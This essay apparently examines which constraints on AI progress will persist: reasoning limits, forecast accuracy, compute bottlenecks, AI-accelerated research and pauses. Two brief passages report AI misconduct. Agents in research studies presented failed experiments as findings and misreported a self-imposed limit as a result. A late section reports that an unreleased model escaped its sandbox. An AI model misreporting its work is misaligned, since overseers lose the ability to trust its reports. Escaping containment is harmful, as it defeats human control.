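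Suppose a ball is under the second of five cups, and someone swaps cups 2 and 5, then 1 and 5, then 1 and 3, then 3 and 4. The ball moves to position 5, then 1, then 3, then 4. Every swap acts on the result of the one before. A model that answers in one pass has the same number of layers for four swaps as for four million, so a long enough list will defeat it. (The proof relies on a conjecture that most specialists believe but nobody has proved.)

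The problem becomes easy if the model can write down the ball's position after each swap. Each note depends only on the previous note and the next swap, and the number of passes now grows with the list. Such notes are a *chain of thought*. Merrill and Sabharwal worked out how much a model gains from notes of different lengths:

| Written steps for an input of n tokens | What the model can compute |
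|---|---|
| None | Only problems that a circuit of fixed depth can solve |
| About log n | Slightly more at best, and still not routes in a network |
| About n | Also anything that means tracking a fixed number of states, such as the cups |
| Any fixed power of n | Everything an ordinary computer can solve in a time that grows as a power of n |

In the last row, the model has no special limitation. But the proof concerns a slightly idealised transformer, and it shows that suitable parameters exist, not that training will find them. The model also needs time to write out its steps. The number of steps needed to find a route through a network may grow with the square of the input's length, which means about a million steps for a network described in 1,000 tokens. Merrill and Sabharwal expect such long chains to be impractical for large models.

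The theorem also doesn't specify how long an input must be before a single pass fails. Each layer could in principle merge neighbouring pairs of swaps into single rearrangements of the cups, so ten layers would be enough for 1,000 swaps, and 100 layers for 2¹⁰⁰. Real models fail on far shorter inputs because of what they have learned, not because of the theorem. The theorem therefore describes a design limit on answering without written steps, which developers were already getting around in 2022.

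### A proof that some errors are unavoidable

Ziwei Xu, Sanjay Jain and Mohan Kankanhalli proved in *Hallucination is Inevitable* (2024) that no language model can be right about everything. They number all possible models and all possible questions, then define the correct answer to question 1 as something other than model 1's answer, the correct answer to question 2 as something other than model 2's answer, and so on. Every model is then wrong at least once. In a longer version of the argument, every model is wrong infinitely often.

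This is a fundamental limit, but it applies to every computer program and is almost useless for forecasting. A model that was wrong only about questions 10, 100, 1,000 and so on would make infinitely many errors, but only nine in the first billion questions. The correct answers in the proof are also chosen specifically to make the models wrong, so it doesn't show that models will be wrong about anything people want to know. The result rules out a guarantee that a model will never be wrong, but it is compatible with any error rate that a user could measure.

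### Multiplication and compounding errors

Nouha Dziri, Ximing Lu and colleagues tested language models on multi-step reasoning in *Faith and Fate* (2023). GPT-4, then the best model available, got only 59% of three-digit by three-digit multiplications right and did far worse with longer numbers. When the researchers trained the older GPT-3 on a large set of multiplications, it did well on problems of the sizes in its training data but failed on larger ones. They concluded that models were matching patterns from their training instead of learning the procedure, and argued that small errors would inevitably build up over many steps.

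*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025) gives the arithmetic behind this kind of argument. If a model gets each token right with probability p, it gets all T tokens right with probability p^T. For a 10,000-token answer, the chance of getting every token right is 37% if accuracy per token is 99.99%, and below 0.005% if it is 99.9%.

The formula is correct, but it assumes that the error rate stays the same and that nothing corrects the errors. Better training can reduce the error rate, and a tenfold reduction lets a model work about ten times as long before it fails. In *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT* (2024), Yuntian Deng, Yejin Choi and Stuart Shieber trained the smallest version of GPT-2, a 2019 model, to multiply with written steps, then gradually removed the steps. The model reached up to 99% accuracy on nine-digit by nine-digit problems without writing any steps.

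Correction helps even more. A model that gets each step wrong 1% of the time has practically no chance of completing a million steps. But if 11 attempts vote on every step and their errors are independent, the majority is wrong less than once in two billion steps, and the whole task succeeds more than 99.9% of the time. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system that used voting to complete a puzzle of more than a million moves. Voting fails if all the attempts share the same misunderstanding, so it works best on tasks where each step is simple.

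### The Illusion of Thinking

That puzzle was the Tower of Hanoi, which had become famous among AI researchers a few months earlier. The solver must move a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With N disks this takes at least 2^N − 1 moves, so each extra disk roughly doubles the minimum number of moves. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh et al., 2025), a paper from Apple, used this puzzle and three others to test *reasoning models*, which write a long chain of thought before they answer. The models had 25 attempts at each puzzle size, with up to 64,000 tokens per attempt.

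Reasoning models did better than ordinary ones on puzzles of medium difficulty, but beyond a certain size both kinds solved almost nothing. On the Tower of Hanoi, reasoning models began to fail at seven or eight disks. As the puzzles approached that size, the models wrote shorter chains of thought, although they had plenty of tokens left. They did no better when the prompt contained the full procedure for solving the puzzle. Shojaee and colleagues suggested that current methods "may be encountering fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning".

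Lawsen replied within days, in a comment written largely by the model Claude Opus, and raised three objections:

- **Output length:** Models sometimes stopped because the list of moves was getting too long, and one wrote that it was doing so.
- **Unsolvable cases:** In another of the puzzles, River Crossing, pairs of people have to cross in a small boat. With six or more pairs and a boat for three, no solution exists, yet Apple's test counted these cases as failures.
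- **Format:** When Lawsen asked for a short program that solves the 15-disk puzzle, several models nearly always got it right, though he ran only a few trials.

The second objection was correct, and Shojaee and colleagues removed the larger River Crossing puzzles from a revised version. The first is weaker, because at ten tokens a move, 64,000 tokens are enough for 12 disks, and the models failed well before reaching that size. Shojaee and colleagues add in the revised version that with eight disks, the first illegal move typically came after about 40 of the 255 moves. A model that had only stopped early would have left a correct but incomplete list.

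The third objection shows that the models knew the procedure, which is compatible with Shojaee and colleagues' finding that they could not carry it out reliably move by move. A constant error rate per move would explain much of the apparent sudden collapse. DeepSeek-R1 solved the puzzle with eight disks in 18.2% of attempts, which corresponds to 99.3% accuracy on each move. At that accuracy, it would solve five disks 81% of the time, nine disks 3% of the time and ten disks 0.1% of the time.

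A steady error rate doesn't explain all of these results, however. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made more than 100 correct moves with ten disks, but with twelve disks it failed before the fiftieth move. It also failed at River Crossing with three pairs, which takes only 11 moves. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that models had seen few examples of that puzzle.

Later tests partly supported each side. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) reports that models could solve River Crossing with more than 100 pairs when every case was solvable, but still had trouble with the Tower of Hanoi at around eight disks. The million-move solution, which used 20 disks, followed in November 2025. It relied on a system that split the work into single moves and checked them, so one model writing out the whole answer might still have failed. The Apple experiments had found a real weakness in how models of early 2025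 worked on their own, but gave no reason to think it would last.

### The slowdown reported in 2024

In November 2024 The Information reported that OpenAI's next large model improved on GPT-4 by less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, told Reuters that the gains from ever larger pretraining had levelled off. On 18 December Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published an article in their newsletter, now called AI as Normal Technology, with the title *Is AI progress slowing down?*

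Two days later OpenAI announced o3, a reasoning model. It raised the best score on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, from 2% to 24%. The reports may well have been right about pretraining at the time, but developers had found another way to improve their models by training them to reason and giving them more time to do it.

The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one scale, shows no slowdown since then. Epoch AI set the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150. According to *The Epoch Brief - November 11, 2026*, Claude Fable 5.2 reached a record 174 that month. The best score rose by 20 points in the first 14 months and by 24 in the next 15.

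A steady rise in the index is weaker evidence about abilities that are hard to test. Scores also vary between fields that are easy to test. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 170 on the mathematics version of the index but 164 on the software engineering version. Models also now score close to the maximum on the older tests. A May 2026 article listed in Epoch AI's *AI in math* argues that new reasoning tests will have to give up at least one convenience, such as short tasks or easy grading.

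### How forecasts of AI progress have scored

Scored forecasts show whether people in general expected too little of AI, or whether a few wrong claims have had too much attention. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher, paid professional forecasters to predict the best scores on four tests. One of them was MATH, a set of competition problems that his group had just released. The best model then solved 6.9% of them. Half a year before the Apple experiments, 421 people took part in a similar survey about the end of 2025. Their median forecasts, and those of Steinhardt's forecasters for June 2022, compare with the results as follows:

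| Test | Date | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | June 2022 | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | June 2022 | 57.1% | 68% |
| FrontierMath | End of 2025 | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; expert = 1) | End of 2025 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | End of 2025 | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | End of 2025 | 62% | 82% |
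| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | End of 2025 | 88% | 80.9% |

The forecasters had expected models to reach 50% on MATH in 2025, but models did so in 2022. Steinhardt (2022), in *AI forecasting one year in*, recalls that even the 2025 forecast had seemed surprisingly high to him. He also paid Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a strong record, to predict the score for 2026. They gave only about a one in four chance that it would be higher than the score models had already reached by mid-2022.

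The 50.3% result came out on the last day that counted, so the forecasters would have looked much better if the contest had ended a day earlier. But they were also too confident and should have allowed for a wider range of scores. A commenter on Steinhardt's post observed that researchers had tried only a few methods on MATH by 2021. A low score on a new test was therefore weak evidence of how hard the problems would remain.

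The tournament on existential risk found the same bias. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored 169 people who made forecasts in 2022. Some were experts in the subjects, and others were *superforecasters*, people with an outstanding record on other questions. The two groups were about equally accurate on the 38 questions resolved by mid-2025, but both underestimated AI. The Forecasting Research Institute reports how likely they had thought the results that followed:

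| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. These four surprises should not count as four independent mistakes, because anyone who underestimated language models in general would have made all of them. Skill at forecasting other subjects evidently did not help much.

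Other forecasts were too high. Steinhardt's forecasters overestimated how quickly image classifiers would become harder to fool with deliberately altered pictures. In the 2025 survey, the forecast for SWE-bench Verified was seven points too high. The participants also expected 2% of Americans to call technology the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6% did. However, they underestimated the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, predicting $16 billion when the figure was $30.4 billion, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*.

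The *Predictions* page of the State of AI Report scores the report's yearly forecasts. Of its eight predictions about hardware, three came true within a year, one partly did and four did not. Some of the failed predictions were wrong only about timing. In 2023, the report predicted that someone would spend more than $1 billion training a single model within a year, but this took longer.

The forecasts for 2025 were much better than those of 2021, with two almost exact, two too low and one too high. Some participants had the advantage of answering after they had seen o3's results. The participants also followed AI closely, and half of them expected machines to do every task better than people by 2030, so their accuracy is weak evidence about experts in general.

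Even extending a trend gave too low a forecast for 2026. In January, a forecaster extended the trend in the Epoch Capabilities Index and predicted a score of 169 by the end of the year, five points below the record set in November. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) adds that the same person's forecast for the length of software tasks AI could complete already looked too cautious by early March.

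### Proofs that a computer can check

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, 2026) reports that Alpöge found the proof with Claude. *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (GeekRadar, 2026) reports that in December an OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a major open problem about the shapes of spaces. Anyone who had concluded from the Tower of Hanoi that language models couldn't sustain long chains of exact reasoning was wrong.

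The Riemann proof consisted of 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. If Claude had written each line with 99.99% accuracy and without a checker, the proof would have contained about 1,700 errors. A checker lets the model find and rewrite faulty lines, so errors don't build up. The same kind of check supplies the feedback for reinforcement learning.

Much other work has no such checker. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see "a growing chasm between AI performance on verifiable and open-ended tasks". They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research. But most tests of that possibility use tasks that are easy to grade, which they think makes automation look closer than it is.

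### How models do when success is hard to check

The main evidence for the gap comes from Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*. They gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished research papers. For each paper, an agent had six days, $3,000 of model use and extra computing power for experiments. The researchers who wrote the papers then graded the agents' work as they would a conference submission.

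The agents did all the programming without help, but the graders rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents tested good ideas on tiny or artificial datasets and presented the failures as findings. They abandoned their most ambitious goals within ten hours and used less than half of their budget for model use. They had other AI systems review their drafts dozens of times, and none of the reviews recommended acceptance. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats instead of redesigning the research. A second model, tested on one of the questions, failed in nearly all the same ways.

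Two papers are a very small sample. The graders knew that an AI had written the work and may have preferred their own approach. The agents ran on models that have since been replaced, mainly Claude Opus 4.8. Kapoor and Narayanan wrote both this study and the article about the chasm, so the two are not independent support for the same view.

Epoch AI found a similar pattern when it tried to automate its own staff's work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best models met 65% of the requirements a human employee would have to meet. They did better at programming and data analysis than at tasks requiring judgement. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a limit so low that 22% of its runs produced no answer, then reported this as a finding about the models it was testing. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested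 six models, including the two with the highest scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and none met the standard for employees.

But Epoch AI had to remove one task, making basic charts, because a model could now usually do it acceptably on the first attempt. Hong and colleagues expect other tasks to follow. Work that meets 65% of the requirements still needs a person to fix it, so steady improvement may have little visible effect until a model meets almost all of them.

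*TasteVal* (2026) provides the best evidence that research judgement is improving. In this test, the model chooses which experiments to run and draws the conclusions, while a fixed coding agent does the programming. Claude Opus 5.5 used experimental computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best human expert on each task (uncertainty range 1.15 to 4.37). Models' efficiency had doubled every three months since December 2025. At that rate, they would have matched the experts less than four months earlier. Opus 5.5 also cost about a thirtieth as much as the experts.

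*TasteVal* used tasks that were deliberately easy to verify and gave quick feedback, so its results don't contradict those of Kirgis and colleagues. An agent that can see within minutes whether an experiment worked may choose experiments well and still be unable to tell when a research question has been answered.

Whether the gap lasts therefore depends largely on how well skills learned with quick feedback transfer to tasks that lack it. In Asterisk's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, the forecaster Ajeya Cotra asks Narayanan what would happen if models could learn mostly from games and code and apply those skills elsewhere. Narayanan agrees that this is worth watching for. He expects models to need experience inside real organisations, which would slow them down because it takes time to collect.

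The models that failed at Epoch AI are excellent programmers, which suggests that skill on verifiable tasks still only partly carries over to open-ended work. The failures don't show that the gap is growing, because that would require giving similar open-ended work to successive models and grading it the same way. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat their study with more papers and newer models. If the newer models still abandon good questions within hours while their scores on verifiable tasks keep rising, the case for a lasting gap will be much stronger.

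## Tests for judging which AI constraints will last

AI agents may go on failing at open-ended research for months or for decades, and forecasters have to judge which before anyone knows. For most of the older technologies, the answer is now in:

| Constraint | Forecast or trend | What happened | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voltage of power lines | Ceiling of about 60,000 volts (1898) | Lines now run at 1.1 million volts | Design limit |
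| Slow gains from factory motors | Productivity almost flat, 1909–1919 | Output per hour rose 72% in the next decade | Bottleneck |
| Efficiency of American coal plants | Tenfold improvement up to 1960 | Stuck near 33% for half a century | Design limit |
| Optical lithography | End at 1.44 microns (late 1970s) | 0.043 microns in one exposure | Design limit |
| Processor clock speed | 28.8 gigahertz by 2016 (2001) | About 6 gigahertz, in short bursts | Design limit |
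| Voice modems | About 36,000 bits per second | Modems stopped there; DSL reached 8 million on the same wires | Design limit |
| Capacity of a glass fibre | Demand would outgrow it by about 2020 | The limit held; carriers lit more fibres | Design limit |
| Supply of fibre | Shortage (2000) | Glut | No constraint |

Six of the eight cases were design limits, but this doesn't show how often declared limits turn out to be design limits, because writers retell the striking cases. Calling something a design limit also doesn't tell us when it will end. Clock speeds reached a design limit around 2005 and have risen little since.

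### Seven tests and where they fail

Forecasters can start by writing the claimed limit as a formula and marking which terms are fixed by laws of nature. Rayleigh's formula for optical resolution is sound physics, but experts put in values for the lens and k1 that no law required. A term that no law fixes may still not change. No law fixed the steam temperature of coal plants in 1965, yet American plants got no more efficient after that because hotter steam cost more than the coal it saved.

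The fixed terms in a physical limit determine the headroom, or how much improvement is still possible. When headroom is small, forecasters can rule out large gains. The newest lithography machines can improve by only a factor of about 2.4 in a single exposure, so better optics can't repeat the gains made since the 1970s. Large headroom doesn't guarantee progress, and it would have misled anyone forecasting clock speeds. Even today's transistors use more than 10,000 times Landauer's minimum energy, but clock speeds stopped rising twenty years ago because of heat.

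Cost forecasts need a separate minimum for each component of the cost. Coal power could never cost less than the coal it burns, and a single curve for total cost would have hidden that limit. But some apparent minimums are only costs that fall slowly. The cost of new onshore wind farms has already fallen below the minimum that was extrapolated for wind power.

A real limit matters less if people can bypass it. ADSL bypassed the speed limit on voice modems, and an American committee had chosen its transmission method by 1993, when engineers were still discussing how fast those modems could go. X-ray lithography looked like an equally good way around the limits of optical lithography, but IBM never solved the problems with its masks. Checking whether a bypass will work therefore has to cover everything it depends on.

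A temporary constraint can decide a forecast if removing it takes longer than the period the forecast covers. A chip plant takes four or five years to build, so one ordered today will add nothing to computing power in 2029 but could add a great deal in 2033. Global Crossing relied on this kind of reasoning and went bankrupt because its competitors laid cables sooner than it expected.

Claims about demand often fail simple arithmetic. Oncor, an electricity utility based in Dallas, had requests from data centres for 293 gigawatts (GW) at the end of September 2026, according to Nexithon Technologies' *The 2,061-Gigawatt Waiting Room* (2026). Its record load is 33.3 GW. The requests are also almost three times the 100 GW that AI will use worldwide in 2030 if it keeps growing as it did in 2025, according to a projection cited by Gillett. At $50 billion per gigawatt, the data centres would cost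 nearly $15 trillion, or about 15 years of worldwide spending on AI chips and data centres at the 2026 rate. Most of them clearly won't exist by 2030. Oncor put only 45 GW into a new state process for sorting serious projects from the rest, and 10 GW of that was already running. But the same arithmetic would have misled someone in 1994 who estimated internet demand from the users and habits of the time, because traffic grew almost 100-fold over the next two years.

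When a new technology brings disappointing results, forecasters can ask whether its users are still reorganising, as users of electric motors were. David and Wright applied the same reasoning to computers in 2003 and saw signs of faster productivity growth ahead, but growth slowed again from about 2005. A forecaster who blames slow gains on reorganisation should therefore set a date by which the gains must appear.

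### How much a shortage delays progress

People usually describe a shortage by how far it reduces the total, which makes a delay look like a ceiling. Suppose training compute normally grows fourfold a year, but a power shortage reduces this to twofold for three years:

| Year | Normal growth | With the shortage |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 4 | 2 |
| 2 | 16 | 4 |
| 3 | 64 | 8 |

Training compute ends up eight times lower. At fourfold growth, developers need only 1.5 years to gain a factor of eight, since 4^1.5 = 8. If normal growth then resumes, they reach every later level of compute 1.5 years late. In general,

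delay = years of slow growth × (1 − log of slow growth ÷ log of normal growth)

With threefold growth instead of twofold, the delay is 3 × (1 − 0.79) years, or about seven months. If growth stays at twofold permanently, the delay lengthens by six months every year. Under a true ceiling, developers never reach the higher levels. Forecasters can't tell from the first three years of data which of these is happening, so they have to judge from the constraint itself.

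### When one input can't replace another

People can sometimes make up for a shortage of one input by using more of another. AI research needs both labour and computing power for experiments. If AI systems could supply almost unlimited research labour, progress would depend on how far that labour could make up for a fixed number of chips.

Economists measure this with the *elasticity of substitution*, written σ (sigma). It is the percentage by which a cost-minimising firm changes the ratio of two inputs when their relative price changes by 1%. If wages double relative to the price of computing and a company responds by using four times as much computing per researcher, σ is 2. If it keeps the ratio the same, σ is 0. When the two inputs matter equally, a standard formula for their combined effect is

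research effort = [½ × compute^((σ − 1)/σ) + ½ × labour^((σ − 1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ − 1))

With compute fixed, extra labour multiplies research effort as follows:

| σ | 10 times the labour | 100 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | no limit |
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 | no limit |

Below 1, the scarcer input ends up setting the pace. At 1 or above, enough labour can make up for any shortage of chips.

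Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ for AI research. In an *intelligence explosion*, AI systems improve AI, the improved systems do better research, and progress keeps accelerating. In Whitfill and Wu's model, this can happen without extra chips if σ is above 1 and the added research effort outweighs the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. If σ is below 1, it can happen only if ideas become easier to find as algorithms improve, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

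One estimate uses 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to wages over that period, and the companies used much more of it per researcher. This gives an elasticity of substitution (σ) between computing and research labor of 2.58. A value above 1 suggests that more research labor could make up for scarce computing, so chips would not be a lasting obstacle.

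Whitfill and Wu then tried a second specification, which counts experiments near the size of the leading models instead of raw computing power. If computing gets 30% cheaper in a year while leading models use four times as much of it, a full-scale experiment costs 2.8 times as much. This specification gave a σ of −0.10. Their model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

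The data are too poor to choose between these results. Companies rarely disclose how much computing they use for research, so Whitfill and Wu assumed that it was always a third of training compute, based on one report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption fixes the number of full-scale experiments, and they warn that it could make the second estimate badly wrong. The first estimate also fell to 0.89, just below the dividing line, when they calculated computing prices differently.

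Much depends on how well small experiments predict full-scale results. If researchers can learn what they need from runs a thousandth of the size, a company can do many more useful experiments with the same chips. Whitfill and Wu treat researchers' skill at learning from small runs as constant, but *TasteVal*'s results suggest that AI may be improving it.

Computing power for experiments is one of several inputs that could run short. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) also lists human labour and the computing power for running AI researchers and for training. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) applies the same idea to the tasks within research, and assumes that doing more of one task can't easily make up for doing less of another. Under that assumption, progress depends on how quickly AI learns the tasks that only people can still do.

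### AI speeding up its own development

The most direct evidence on whether AI can loosen these bottlenecks comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, which evaluates AI models, spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing staff. It estimated that since October 2025 the company had been improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the central estimate as 1.9 times the earlier pace, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

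*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's result ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how it analysed the data, and was 1.4 when it included models from other developers. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. It tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI.

If AI has doubled the pace of overall progress, it must have sped up research labour by much more than a factor of two. Capability depends on both training compute and software, and only software progress sped up. If the two had contributed equally, software would have to improve three times as fast for overall progress to double. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, allows for a software speed-up of two to three times. If labour and experiments matter equally and σ, the elasticity of substitution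 between them, is 1, research effort grows with the square root of labour, so labour must have increased four- to ninefold. Anthropic's staff informally estimate their own speed-up at about twelvefold.

This is hard to reconcile with a σ of zero, at which extra labour would have achieved nothing. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, agrees that the result counts against the most extreme view of compute bottlenecks but notes that it doesn't test moderate ones. At a σ of 0.5, for instance, reducing the weight on compute from a half to a fifth raises the cap on research effort from 2 to 5, so progress could double now and still level off later. Davidson adds that experimental computing may have grown faster, in which case AI labour would account for less of the result.

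METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Outsiders can't check this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, including its analysis of specific bottlenecks (Mowshowitz 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). The acceleration could also fade. Cotra explains that faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so AI's contribution must keep growing just to maintain the new pace.

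This gives forecasters less reason to expect software constraints to last than construction constraints. AI that finds better training methods gets more out of installed chips, but AI has not yet been shown to shorten the wait for electrical transformers.

### The tests applied to AI in December 2026

The table applies the tests to the main constraints on AI up to the end of 2030. High confidence means about a 90% chance that the judgement will hold, medium about 70%, and low only slightly above 50%. These figures are estimates, because the tests don't produce probabilities.

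| Constraint | Type | Judgement to the end of 2030 | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid connection | Bottleneck | Delays many sites, but does not prevent a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP | Medium |
| Chips and memory | Bottleneck | Supply keeps growing, but the largest training runs grow more slowly than they have since 2020 | High |
| Money | Bottleneck | The likeliest cause of a sharp slowdown | Medium |
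| Human text | Fundamental limit on fresh text | Holds back small languages and hard-to-check subjects more than mathematics and code | Medium |
| Latency | Design limit | Does not limit the largest training runs | High |
| Energy per operation | Design limit | Still falling in 2030 | High |
| Open-ended tasks | Unknown, probably a bottleneck | The gap with easily checked tasks narrows but remains | Low |
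| Adoption | Bottleneck | Economic gains stay well behind what models can do | High |

The grid would look like a much worse constraint if judged by lead time alone. New grid infrastructure can take 5 to 15 years, compared with one to three for a data centre, according to Mercer (2026), in *Why some data centers wait years for electricity*. The constraint is less severe because developers can work around the delay by generating power on site or agreeing to use less at peak times. Martucci (2026), in *The data center boom continues apace, but projects face mounting obstacles*, reports that they are turning to such options, but also describes local opposition and shortages of equipment and skilled labour, which on-site gas turbines do not solve.

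The case for slower growth in training runs is that their share of the world's chips can't keep rising. A sudden loss of confidence among investors would slow growth sooner, but the tests are little help in predicting one, because no formula describes how much investors will lend, and they can change their minds much faster than anyone can build a power station. The constraints also affect one another. If money became scarce, many requests in Oncor's queue would disappear, and the grid would look less like a bottleneck.

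The supply of human text is the only fundamental limit in the table, but estimates of its size have changed so much that it is far more certain that the limit exists than when AI training will reach it. The limits on latency and energy are easier to calculate, and current trends would not reach either by the end of 2030, although the estimate for silicon is optimistic.

Confidence is lowest for open-ended tasks because nobody has a formula for what limits models there, so the headroom can't be measured. Evidence of faster progress doesn't settle whether this limit will last, because METR studied well-specified tasks and Epoch AI warns that the acceleration in its own measures may not extend to work that is harder to check. The history of motors and computers supports the direction of the judgement about adoption, but not any particular length of delay.

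### Constraints by choice

Governments and companies can also decide to slow AI down. Forecasters can't predict such a decision from physics or lead times, and a pause needs no construction, so it can begin or end within days. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI paused its frontier training in August 2026 after an unreleased model escaped from its *sandbox*, the isolated environment where the company was running it. In November, Anthropic's chief executive announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment.

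A pause delays progress only as far as it affects the binding constraint. Anthropic's other research continued during the pause, and *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) reports a modelled delay to dangerous capabilities of only two or three days, an estimate Lifland considers slightly too low.

Amodei has also proposed a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company may use a much stronger new model to develop the next one. Lifland estimates that this would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimates that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months. The effect is modest because researchers can keep using the previous model,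 which is only slightly worse. The delay can exceed 60 days because the wait applies to each new model. Both estimates come from the AI Futures Project's forecasting models, so their agreement is weak support for either.

Competition makes voluntary pauses hard to sustain. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of leading AI companies wrote that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI research. Amodei wants legislation that includes speed limits but opposes a general pause.

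Forecasters can handle such choices by making one forecast without new restrictions, then separately estimating how likely a restriction is, what it would slow and how long it would last. A law that held growth in training compute to twofold for three years would cause a 1.5-year delay, the same as the power shortage in the earlier example. But builders have a reason to end a shortage, while a law can stay in force for as long as governments want. For example, the 1963 treaty that helped stop nuclear excavation still applies.
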